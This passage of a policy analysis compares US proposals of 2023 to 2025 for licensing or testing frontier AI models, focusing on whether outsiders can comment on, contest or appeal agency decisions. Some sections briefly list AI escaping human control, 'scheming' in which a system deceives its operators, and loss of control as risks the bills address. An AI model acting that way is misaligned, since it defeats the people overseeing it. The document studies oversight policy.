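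| 8. Do outside advisers review decisions? | Not addressed | None |
| 9. Who may sue over a license? | Not addressed | Private suits against AI companies only |

Blumenthal and Hawley did not rule out any form of public participation. Their framework was a short outline, which would usually leave out procedure, and a later bill could have added it. Otherwise, the defaults of the Administrative Procedure Act would have applied.

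Hawley did care about openness in Congress's own work. That month Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was preparing a closed meeting on AI with technology executives, labor leaders and civil society groups. Hawley thought executives had too much influence in such meetings. "I'm just disappointed that this isn't happening in public," he told the New York Times (Kang, 2023, *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*). The same objection applies to an agency that meets applicants privately before licensing them.

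### A scientist who objects to a license

Suppose Congress had enacted the outline word for word and let the general Act govern whatever it left out. A company has applied for a license. A university virologist suspects that the company's new model gives dangerous help with pathogens and that the company's own testers have missed it.

Her best formal opportunity would have come earlier, when the oversight body wrote its general rules. She could have proposed a mandatory test of whether a model helps with pathogens, and the body would have had to respond if her comment was significant. She could also petition for such a rule later, but neither step would let her contest this company's application.

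A virologist might not know about a license application, because the agency would have no duty to announce it. If she heard about it from a journalist or a colleague at the company, she would still need evidence. The framework's provision of data for independent researchers could help, but the outline does not define an independent researcher or specify whether access begins before release. It also provides for access to data, not use of the model, and she would need to ask the model questions to find out whether it gives dangerous answers.

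She could still write to the agency under section 555 of the Act, and a good letter might persuade the staff to audit the company. But she could not compel an audit, demand a hearing, see the company's reply or question its experts. If the agency denied a formal written request from her, it would have to give her a brief explanation.

Once the agency granted the license, she could try to sue the agency under the general Act. She would first have to show a concrete personal injury, and professional concern about a pandemic would probably not be enough. The doctors who challenged the FDA's rules on mifepristone failed to show such an injury. She might have a better case if the agency or the company withheld data the new law entitled her to see, since courts sometimes treat that as an injury. Winning would get her the data but leave the license in force.

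After release, she could test the model, publish her results and ask the agency to revoke the license. She could also alert a state attorney general, if Congress had given those officials enforcement powers. She could sue the company if the model harmed her, for example by exposing her private data, and she might testify as an expert in a case brought by someone else it harmed.

The company would be in a much stronger position throughout. It would know when the review began, could meet the staff and answer their doubts, and could easily show injury in court if the agency refused the license.

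### Reception

Microsoft, a likely applicant for a license, welcomed the framework. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for the September hearing, Smith (2023) called it a "strong and positive step", though he acknowledged "a large variety of hugely important details" still to work through. He also praised its "safety brakes", but used the term for a proposal of his own, a way to shut down AI that controls a power grid or another critical system. The framework's examples of safety brakes are notice that AI is making a decision and a right to human review.

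Kang expected resistance from other technology companies, since IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which released its models openly, had objected to licensing two months before the framework appeared. Axios reported his fear that it would let a handful of firms continue advanced research and shut out nearly everyone else. Reason made a similar argument against the senators' plan, resembling one Marcus had made in May, and added that the cost of licensing might push startups to sell themselves. The objection is serious for a license based on company programs, because large companies already have the compliance staff to run them.

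Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the government would have to define the key elements of AI safety, responsibility and harm before it could properly license companies. CSET offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point for cataloging harms. It was not arguing against licensing, since its director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Definitions would also matter to outside objectors, who cannot easily show that a company falls short of a standard if the law requires only a "risk management" program and never specifies which risks the company must reduce, or by how much.

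Anna Lenhart, who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that it was refreshing to see senators act without waiting for more expert forums. But she doubted that one body could have all the technical and legal knowledge needed to oversee uses as different as self-driving cars, health care and housing. The Center for AI Policy wanted the law to set specific criteria for which systems need a license, after consultation with "diverse stakeholders". It also suggested a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection. The consultation would have given outsiders a say in the criteria, but not in decisions on particular licenses.

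A year later, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told the subcommittee that an independent oversight organization and mandatory transparency, as in the framework, would be important steps. He also said that if a technology seriously endangers everybody, ordinary people should have a part in decisions about reducing the danger. The framework provided no way for them to take part in such decisions before a license was granted.

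### The planned bill

At the September hearing, Blumenthal invited criticism of the framework and said he hoped to have legislation "at least by the end of this year", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reported that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by then.

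The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill in 2023. In June they had introduced a separate bill on one point in the framework, the removal of Section 230 protection for generative AI. On December 13 Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Hawley's office. Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) records that a group of civil society organizations had also written to Senate leaders against the bill.

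In September 2024 Blumenthal was still calling the plan a "draft framework". He thanked Durbin for supporting its principles but said he would not hold him to supporting the bill, "because the text is important". He hoped to have that text "very, very shortly". He and Hawley introduced a bill a year later. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) says it would bar the release of advanced models that had not met federal safety criteria.

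## Drafts of 2023 and 2024 that spelled out an agency's procedures

Three longer drafts from the same period cover procedure in more detail than Blumenthal and Hawley did. Two are Senate bills to regulate large digital platforms, such as social networks and search engines, and they reach AI models only indirectly. The third, which an advocacy group wrote as a template for Congress, would have required permits for frontier models themselves. The bill from Senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont has the most detailed public rights but no license requirement.

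### The Bennet–Welch platform commission

Senators Bennet and Welch, both Democrats, introduced the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (S.1671) in May, two days after Altman's testimony. It would have created a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. The President would have appointed the members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could have come from one party (section 6). The Office of Senator Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) cites a consistent pattern of Congress setting up expert bodies to regulate complex new sectors.

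The sponsors took much of the procedure, in places word for word, from the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC's statute. Section 6(k) mentions a "licensee", although nobody would need a license under the bill. The sponsors left out the petition to deny because there would be no license to contest.

The bill's coverage of AI is uncertain. The law firm Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) notes that the sponsors had amended an earlier version to cover content generated by algorithms. Section 3(4) defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary between users, or between users and sellers. The definition includes services that provide their own "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" to users, so a public chatbot might count. A model that a company uses only in-house, or publishes as a file for others to download,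 is harder to describe as an online service.

Under section 5(b), only "systemically important" platforms could face stricter rules on audits, transparency and public risk assessments. To qualify, a platform must have significant engagement among its users, for example through groups or shared posts (section 10(b)). A chatbot that each person uses alone would probably fail that test. Even a platform that passed could release a new model without asking the Commission first.

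### The Code Council

Section 8 would create an 18-member Code Council to draft codes of behavior and technical standards, including standards on algorithmic transparency. Six members would represent platforms, with at least three from systemically important platforms. Six would come from public interest groups, universities and other bodies without commercial ties. The last six would be technical experts in fields such as machine learning. The Commission's chair would choose all 18 members, subject to the Commission's approval.

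Industry would hold a third of the seats, through six platform representatives. Only they could work for or own shares in the companies concerned, although the Commission could grant other members a waiver for a minimal interest if it published the waiver. The Council would meet in public at least once a month, and its chair and vice chair would come from the platform group and the public interest group, swapping posts each year. No seats would be set aside for users. The public interest members would speak for the public without being chosen by it, and would need expertise in a subject such as privacy or consumer protection.

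The bill never calls the Council an advisory committee, but it would work like one, because section 8(g) denies it the power to make rules. A code would pass through these steps under section 8(e):

1. The Commission starts the process on its own initiative, after a vote of the Council or after a petition from the public. It may turn a petition down.
2. The Council drafts a code, accepts feedback from any interested party and publishes a factual record that includes what it received.
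3. Between 180 and 360 days after the start, the Council votes on whether to recommend the code. Members who disagree may attach their views.
4. The Commission takes public comments for 45 to 90 days and publishes them. It then adopts, changes or rejects the code and explains its decision publicly.
5. To put the decision into effect, the Commission makes rules through ordinary notice and comment.

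An outsider could thus comment on the same code up to three times, starting while the Council was still drafting it, which is much more than the Administrative Procedure Act requires. Early comment is valuable because an agency has often settled the main choices by the time it publishes a finished proposal. But the Council's work and the first comment period would take at least 225 days before formal rulemaking began, and AI companies can release several models in that time. The Commission could avoid this delay by making rules directly under section 9, though it would then lose the Council's advice and the extra rounds of comment.

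### Complaints, hearings and appeals

The strongest public right in S.1671 is the right to complain. Under section 16(b), "any person" may petition the Commission about a platform that has broken the law. The Commission must forward the complaint to the platform, which must satisfy it or answer in writing. The Commission must investigate if the platform does not satisfy the complaint or there are reasonable grounds to do so. If the complaint is about whether a platform's practices are lawful, the Commission must issue an order within 180 days of the filing.

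A complainant does not need to have suffered any harm, because section 16(b) forbids the Commission to dismiss a complaint for "the absence of direct damage to the complainant". The virologist in the earlier example could write to a licensing agency but could not make it investigate. Under S.1671, she could force an inquiry into a chatbot that gave dangerous answers if the chatbot counted as a platform and its answers violated the statute or a rule. She could not complain about a danger that no rule yet covered, and the model would normally already be in use by the time she complained.

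The provisions on hearings are vaguer. Section 6(j) lets "any party" appear before the Commission and be heard, in person or through a lawyer, but the bill does not define a party. The term presumably covers a complainant, but may not cover someone who merely has an opinion about the case. Under the same section, the Commission must try to make each proceeding public, with allowances for occasional private meetings and for secrecy about national defense. The section gives no outsider a right to intervene in a case before the Commission.

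The right to intervene appears only in section 18(d), which concerns appeals in court. It lets people defend the Commission's order if they would be harmed by the court reversing or changing it. To challenge an order, a person would use section 18(a), which allows an appeal by anyone "aggrieved" by the order or whose interests it adversely affects. Section 18(a) does not require the person to have been a party before the agency, so challengers would not have faced the requirement that defeated Texas and Fasken in the nuclear waste case.

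They would still need standing under the Constitution. A person with no injury of her own could therefore force an investigation under section 16 but could not appeal if the Commission cleared the platform. Before appealing a decision by the Commission's staff, an aggrieved person would have to ask the Commission to review it, and the Commission could refuse without giving reasons (section 7(c)).

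Under section 12, only a platform or an association of platforms may ask the Commission to stop applying a rule. The Commission must normally publish the request, and it must explain its decision in writing. If it decides to set the rule aside, it must use notice and comment, so members of the public can oppose the exemption before it takes effect. Few of the 2023 licensing proposals gave outsiders a comparable chance to contest favorable treatment of one company.

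The bill would also help some objectors gather evidence. Section 13(c) would let vetted nonprofit researchers with no financial stake use data that the Commission had collected from platforms, as long as they protected users' privacy and the companies' data. Section 6(f) would let the Commission recruit unpaid software engineers and other experts to watch for violations. Both provisions would give outsiders more direct access to the facts than a comment period does, though the Commission would decide who could take part.

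S.1671 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no other action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### The Warren–Graham license for dominant platforms

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham did propose a license in S.2597, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which they introduced in July 2023. Graham had compared an AI agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that May. The bill would have created another new commission for online platforms, sharing enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023).

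The license was for the largest platforms, which the senators called dominant. The commission could revoke it if a company repeatedly and seriously broke the law. Like a professional license, it would cover the operator's conduct as a whole. Google would need one because of its search engine and Meta because of its social network, and neither would have to apply again for each new AI model. A developer without a dominant platform could train and release models of any capability without a license.

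Once a platform has hundreds of millions of users, revoking its license is the decision that matters most to outsiders. The one-sentence official summary in LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists competition, transparency, privacy and national security as the commission's subjects but gives no procedure for granting or revoking a license. Under the general Act's defaults, outsiders could ask the commission to revoke a license but could not compel it to. The commission might also hesitate to do so, because closing a dominant platform would harm its users and the businesses that depend on it as well as its owner.

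The Judiciary Committee, where Graham was then the senior Republican, received S.2597 on July 27, 2023, but no other action is on record.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had suggested changes to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, also wrote a full licensing bill. It first posted the text on March 11, 2024, as the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), to match one part of an action plan by the consulting firm Gladstone AI. It formally announced the bill in April as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. In *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the bill.

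The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The section numbers below follow Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *RTFB* (2024), which summarizes the bill section by section but is not a substitute for its text. Mowshowitz skipped much of what he took to be standard language, including most of the rulemaking provisions in sections 5 and 6. According to an analysis by Google's Gemini model that he reported, those sections let the administrator update technical definitions and speed up some rules, subject to review by Congress. His account does not make clear whether they also shorten public comment.

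Section 4 has much more specific conflict-of-interest rules than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Senior officials could not own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried that the rules were too harsh. They would reduce the risk of capture but also exclude many of the people who best understand the models.

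The bill sorts AI systems into levels of concern, at first partly by the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run.

| Level of concern | Systems covered | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; initially, fewer than 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, at least 10^24 operations and no higher level | Register the training plan and test every month; stop training and report if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
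| High | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would set deployment requirements within 30 months |

Mowshowitz thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly twenty times that amount. But developers at the medium-concern level only had to register and test. They needed the government's consent starting at the high-concern level, which depended on capabilities as well as computing power.

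Under section 9, the agency must consider whether an extremely high-concern system has been mathematically proven to be robustly aligned, meaning it reliably acts as intended. The agency must also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. Mowshowitz thought no such system could currently meet these standards, so the section would in practice forbid deployment until safety methods improved.

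### The permit procedure

A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. Each permit would cover a particular set of hardware, system or set of weights, and a deployment permit would name a particular group of users. A substantial change would require a new application (section 8(b)). The agency could therefore stop a dangerous project at several points, including before training begins. Outsiders could also have several chances to object, if they knew about the applications.

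The procedure would run as follows:

1. The developer applies for the permit it needs. Under section 8(d), specialized tools such as fraud detectors and weather forecasters could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.
2. The agency randomly selects three of its "AI judges", who are human officials appointed by the administrator. Private technical evaluators help them (section 10).
3. The panel scores the application against published criteria. For training, these include a prediction of how the model's capabilities will develop and a plan to halt if the prediction proves wrong. For deployment, they include evidence of alignment and a plan to shut the system down (section 8(i) and (j)).
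4. Within 60 days, the panel is supposed to approve or refuse the permit, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The conditions could include outside audits, limits on computing power and liability insurance (section 8(e)).
5. The company may appeal to a standing board, which can consider the case afresh, and then to the courts (section 11).

Random selection makes it harder for a company to build relationships with the officials who will decide its case. It also means two panels might decide similar applications differently, especially because the criteria leave so much to their discretion. Section 8(f) lets the panel consider an applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Mowshowitz feared this could favor insiders or shut out newcomers, and that an administration might use it to deny a permit to someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk. Yet he thought purely technical rules would be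 too easy for a determined company to evade.

The public has no clear place in these steps. Mowshowitz described no announcement of applications, no public hearing on them and no right for outsiders to intervene. Such provisions may be in passages he skipped, but the appeal he described is for the company, which he considered backwards. Criminal courts let defendants appeal because convicting an innocent person is considered the worst error. In frontier licensing, he argued, the worse error is approving a dangerous model, and a company's appeal can correct only a mistaken refusal.

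Letting outsiders appeal would address the opposite error, granting a permit wrongly, but only if the appeal could delay the permit. This is because a model may be impossible to withdraw once its weights are open for anyone to download, as section 8(k) acknowledges. By comparison, section 18(b) of the Bennet–Welch bill expressly lets a court grant temporary relief while it hears an appeal.

The model bill did provide a substitute for outside objectors. In comments Mowshowitz published, Jules Robins praised the bill for giving a second person inside the agency legal standing to contest a head who was "not being cautious enough". Robins also mentioned a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, who is probably that person. Many American states have a comparable official in utility regulation, a consumer advocate who argues against rate increases on behalf of customers.

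Such a deputy could see technical files that the agency would never give to a member of the public, and would not have to show the agency a personal injury. The virologist could send the deputy her evidence but could not require a challenge, and a deputy who shared the administrator's views might never bring one. Robins also noted that confidentiality rules could stop the deputy from acting. The deputy, who was supposed to represent the public, might then be unable to tell it what was wrong with a model.

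Other provisions would help outsiders mainly after a decision or an accident. Section 13 requires annual reports to Congress with statistics, and section 17 protects whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information about a flawed application. Section 14 lets people sue developers for harm, in some cases without having to prove carelessness. These suits have the same limit as those in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

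### Emergency powers

Section 16 would let the President declare an emergency of up to a year over a national security risk from AI. Extending it would require Congress's approval. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop frontier AI work, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. A final clause would allow any other action consistent with the statute that the administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk. Under section 15, ignoring an emergency order could be a felony.

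Taking public comment before an urgent shutdown would defeat the purpose of the shutdown. Mowshowitz defended the powers by arguing that a President facing an imminent catastrophe could not wait for Congress to pass a law, and he regarded elections as the democratic check. That argument is strong in the first days of an emergency but weaker by the eleventh month, when the agency would have had time to publish its reasons and hear from the people affected. Those people would include the developer and the hospitals, businesses and others relying on a suspended model. Mowshowitz's summary does not mention a later review of this kind.

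Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole permit scheme an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring government permission before someone may speak or publish. Mowshowitz dismissed this as a predictable complaint from Cato and did not address the legal argument.

The bill had no congressional sponsor when the Center for AI Policy released it in April 2024, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The Center published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, again as a model for lawmakers.

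## Two Senate bills for federal review of frontier models, 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, the same month the Center for AI Policy announced its permit bill, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed a framework for licensing frontier models. They turned it into a bill that December. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill in September 2025.

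Under both bills, a federal department would examine the most capable models before release. The 2024 bill would let an official forbid the release of a dangerous model. The 2025 bill would require developers to submit their models for testing, but sets no standard the models must meet.

### The framework of April 2024

The four senators set out their framework in a letter of April 16, 2024, to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. The framework dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would cover models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering. The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

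Developers would have to notify the government before a training run, protect the model from theft, and "obtain a license from the oversight entity prior to release". Licenses would come in tiers. Developers could release a low-risk model as open source, but a riskier one only to vetted customers or, in a limited form, to the public. Without tiers, an official would have to choose between blocking a useful model and letting anyone download it.

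The senators offered four options for where to house oversight:

- A new interagency body, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security.
- The Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the bureau that runs export controls.
- The Energy Department, which oversees the National Laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and classified information.
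- A new agency, on the ground that the risks of frontier models don't fit neatly within any existing one.

The letter compares these options by expertise and coordination but does not discuss how any of them would gather public input. CFIUS would be particularly closed to the public, because it reviews transactions in private and the law exempts companies' filings from public disclosure.

The senators did invite the public to comment on the framework itself, by email until May 17, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, replied on the last day. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI praised the senators' effort but asked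 them to cover AI systems that escape human control, since these could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The senators did not adopt the suggestion. Their bill would bar the government from requiring pre-release evaluations for any risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones.

### The Commerce Department bill

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) on December 19, 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a cosponsor. He was about to retire, and the bill lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

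The senators chose the Commerce Department to house an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would work under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience. They also adopted part of the interagency option by having eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, each lend the Office at least one employee for at least a year (section 4). The bill would authorize $50 million for the Office.

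It covers models, chips and data centers, with very different duties for each.

**Models.** Section 3(3) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and the requirement that a model be general-purpose or designed for a dangerous field. It also requires that the model be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this would exclude a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, which is the kind the Office is supposed to review. A court would probably read the definition alongside the rest of the bill, but the drafting is careless. The Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

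Sellers of advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power would have to check the identity of their foreign customers and report how they do so (sections 5(b) and 8(b)).

S.5616 would require the owner of a data center capable of 10^20 operations per second to report the center's location and the owner's name (section 8(a)). At its theoretical maximum, such a center could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Microsoft had proposed in 2023 that data centers be licensed, whereas S.5616 would only register them.

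A developer would go through these steps:

1. During development, it follows the Office's standards for red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and a separate set of cybersecurity standards, and reports on both (section 8(c)).
2. Before release, it runs an evaluation that the Office has designed and sends in the results with a written notice (section 8(d)).
3. The Under Secretary may open a review and ask for more material. The review must end within 90 days of the Office's acceptance of the notice (section 5(d)).
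4. If the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its release, and must give the developer an explanation (section 5(e)).
5. The developer may demand a second review and may also appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each has a 90-day limit.

The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Hassan's office. The company would administer the test, and the Office would mark it against standard rubrics. This would cost the government little, but a company that tests its own model halfheartedly may miss what the model can do. The Under Secretary could demand "additional materials", which might include access to the model, but the bill does not provide for the Office to run its own tests.

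The evaluation would measure how much a model adds to a baseline, defined as what a person could do without a covered frontier model (section 5(c)). This sensibly avoids counting facts found in any library against a model. But the baseline includes help from AI models below the threshold, so it would rise as those models improved. A new model could then be very dangerous and still score only slightly above the baseline.

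### A license or a power to stop

The April framework called for a license, but the bill may not contain one. Section 9(a) prohibits releasing a model only after the Under Secretary has forbidden its release. The bill does not require a developer that has submitted its results to wait for a review to finish, or even to begin. The Secretary could require a waiting period in regulations on timing under section 8(e), but would not have to.

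The sponsors' press release promised a "presumption of approval". S.5616 does not contain that phrase, but it would have much the same effect, because developers could lawfully release a model unless an official intervened. On this reading, the bill combines mandatory testing with a power to issue stop orders. It sets no waiting period before release, which matters most for openly released models, since a prohibition on day 80 of the review would come too late.

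The senators also dropped the tiers, so the Under Secretary could forbid a release or allow it, but could not formally approve it for vetted customers only. A developer might still negotiate such a limit to avoid a prohibition, and the public would probably not learn the terms.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and other violations would cost up to $1 million a day (section 9).

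### The Energy Department bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) on September 29, 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, but without any condition about a model's purpose (section 3(1)). The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition by rule, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

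This arrangement keeps an agency from expanding its own reach, but it is slower. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can make models more capable without more computing power, so some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require every covered developer to take part in the program and hand over what the Secretary requests, which may include the model's code, training data and weights (section 4(a)). Nobody could release a covered model without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum (section 4(c)), while in S.5616 $1 million a day is the maximum. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes no prison term.

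The duty to take part can apply before training starts, because the definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run (section 3(7)). The Energy Department could therefore ask about a model that a company was still training or using only in-house. S.5616 also imposes duties during development, but its review begins only when somebody wants to release a model.

The bill sets no safety criteria for a model to meet, so a company could learn from the government's testers that its model helps people build weapons and still lawfully release it. Press accounts such as Nextgov's made the bill sound like a licensing law, and Biometric Update wrote of "pre-market approvals". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) more accurately reported that developers would have to submit information and comply with the program's requirements.

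The bill might be stricter in practice than it looks, because it does not define participation and sets no deadline for the tests. The Energy Department could decide that a developer has not participated until testing is over, and so delay a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. Romney's bill at least gives the developer a 90-day limit, an explanation and an appeal.

In *Review*, a post on a chemical facility security blog, Coyle (2025) found that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory authority over developers. He still called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its compulsory disclosures and fines, and was certain it would turn into active regulation. He also noted that the bill provides no new funding. Without money for skilled testers, the program could be slow or superficial.

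The program would look for a much wider range of dangers than Romney's Office would. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and labor markets, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people running it (section 3(2)). This covers what MIRI had asked Romney's group to add. Some of the definitions are too loose to be useful. For example, a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", as ordinary chatbots do every day, counts as a loss-of-control scenario (section 3(12)).

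### The plan for permanent oversight

The program would mainly produce advice for Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to submit a plan for permanent federal oversight that draws on the test results. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and suggest any new office, agency or funding needed to run them (section 5(c)). The Secretary would update the plan every year.

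The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape human control. These options include "potential nationalization" (section 5(b)(8)).

The whole program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would not have to vote on the plan, so it could receive seven years of recommendations without adopting any. The order of events still makes sense, because a testing program could supply some of the evidence for the definitions of safety and harm that CSET wanted settled before any licensing. However, the first year under the bill would be spent studying the need for licensing, which is a drawback if that need is urgent.

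### What Hawley and Blumenthal kept from 2023

The two senators kept the idea from their 2023 outline that a company must deal with the government before it releases a powerful model. They also kept the interest in AI's effects on jobs and some role for independent examiners. They left the license itself and the independent oversight body as subjects for the Energy Secretary's plan.

The two bills would have the government examine different models than the outline would. The outline gave GPT-4 as an example, but outside estimates put its training computation at about a fifth of the S.2938 threshold, so the bill would not cover it. The bill also would not cover a small facial recognition system, which the outline would have covered as a high-risk use.

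S.2938 omits most of what the outline offered to the public. It does not create a public database, require incident reports, or give people the right to know when they are dealing with AI or to have a human review an automated decision. It gives injured people no right to sue and state attorneys general no power to enforce it. It also omits the outline's conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

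The program lacks incident reporting, which makes it less able to meet its own goals. Daniel Ho of Stanford has argued that testing before release is not enough and that the government and the public also need reports of what goes wrong afterward, according to Biometric Update. The Energy Department's yearly updates to Congress would only partly fill that gap, because developers would have no standing duty to report failures.

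### The nine questions

The section numbers in this table refer to each bill's own text.

| Question | S.5616 (Commerce, 2024) | S.2938 (Energy, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What needs permission? | No advance approval on the face of the text; an official may forbid a release (5(e), 9(a)) | Release requires participation in testing, but no passing result (4(b)) |
| 2. Who decides, and does that body promote the industry? | An Under Secretary in a department that also promotes American business (4(d)) | The Energy Secretary, who runs the program but has no express power to refuse a release (5) |
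| 3. Can the public comment on general rules? | Yes, by default; the bill requires regulations within a year and waives nothing (5(f)) | Yes, by default, but the only rule it mentions is a new definition (3(1)(B)) |
| 4. Must the agency announce each case? | No; the results of a review go to the developer (5(d)(6)) | No |
| 5. Is there a public or an applicant's hearing? | Neither; a refused developer gets a second review and an appeal (5(e)(3)–(4)) | Neither |
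| 6. Can outsiders intervene? | No provision | No provision |
| 7. Does the file become public? | No; the Office must set procedures to protect proprietary or sensitive information (5(a)(6)) | No duty to publish and no confidentiality clause; the testing is classified (5(b)(1)) |
| 8. Do outside advisers review decisions? | No; the Office consults other agencies (4(c), 5(d)(3)) | Independent assessments "to the extent feasible", also classified (5(b)(3)) |
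| 9. Who may sue over a release? | No provision | No provision |

Neither bill exempts its agency from ordinary rulemaking. S.5616 sets aside title 5 of the U.S. Code, which contains the Administrative Procedure Act, only for the hiring, pay and removal of up to 50 employees. The public could therefore comment on the regulations for the Commerce Department's reviews, but a comment asking for tests of bias or loss of control would fail because the bill forbids the Office to require them. The Office might also publish its regulations but keep the test questions and scoring rubrics secret, since the bill does not require it to send the rubrics to anyone but Congress.

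Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department would bring in a more generous procedure for public comment, perhaps unintentionally. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the department to let people present their views orally as well as in writing if a proposed rule is likely to have a substantial impact on the economy or on many people or businesses. A rule redefining covered models could well qualify. But S.2938 does not require the Secretary to make rules for the tests, so this right might never apply to the decisions that outsiders care about most.

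The bill from Romney's group would require the Office to protect the information companies send it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no such requirement, and Coyle warned that nothing in it would stop the Energy Department from sharing companies' information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records. That law already exempts trade secrets and classified material. Those exemptions would probably cover most of a developer's file, so the omission would worry companies more than it would help their critics.

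This is also hard to reconcile with the sponsors' promises to inform the public. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from Hawley's office, Hawley said the testing would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, and Blumenthal spoke of giving the public the information it needs. But the bill sends the test reports to the companies and the recommendations to Congress. Members could publish the recommendations, but the bill doesn't require an unclassified version.

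The virologist who suspects that a new model helps with pathogens would have somewhat better prospects under S.5616. Her concern falls within the Office's subject, and she might persuade the Under Secretary by letter to open a review. But she might not know that the developer had given notice, and if the Under Secretary decided against a review, she would have little chance of challenging that decision in court. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

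Under S.2938 she might take part as one of the independent assessors. She would then see far more than any intervenor in a nuclear case, but she could not tell the public what she had found, because the assessments are classified. If she were not an assessor, even persuading the Energy Department that she was right would not stop the release.

### The request for a vote in September 2026

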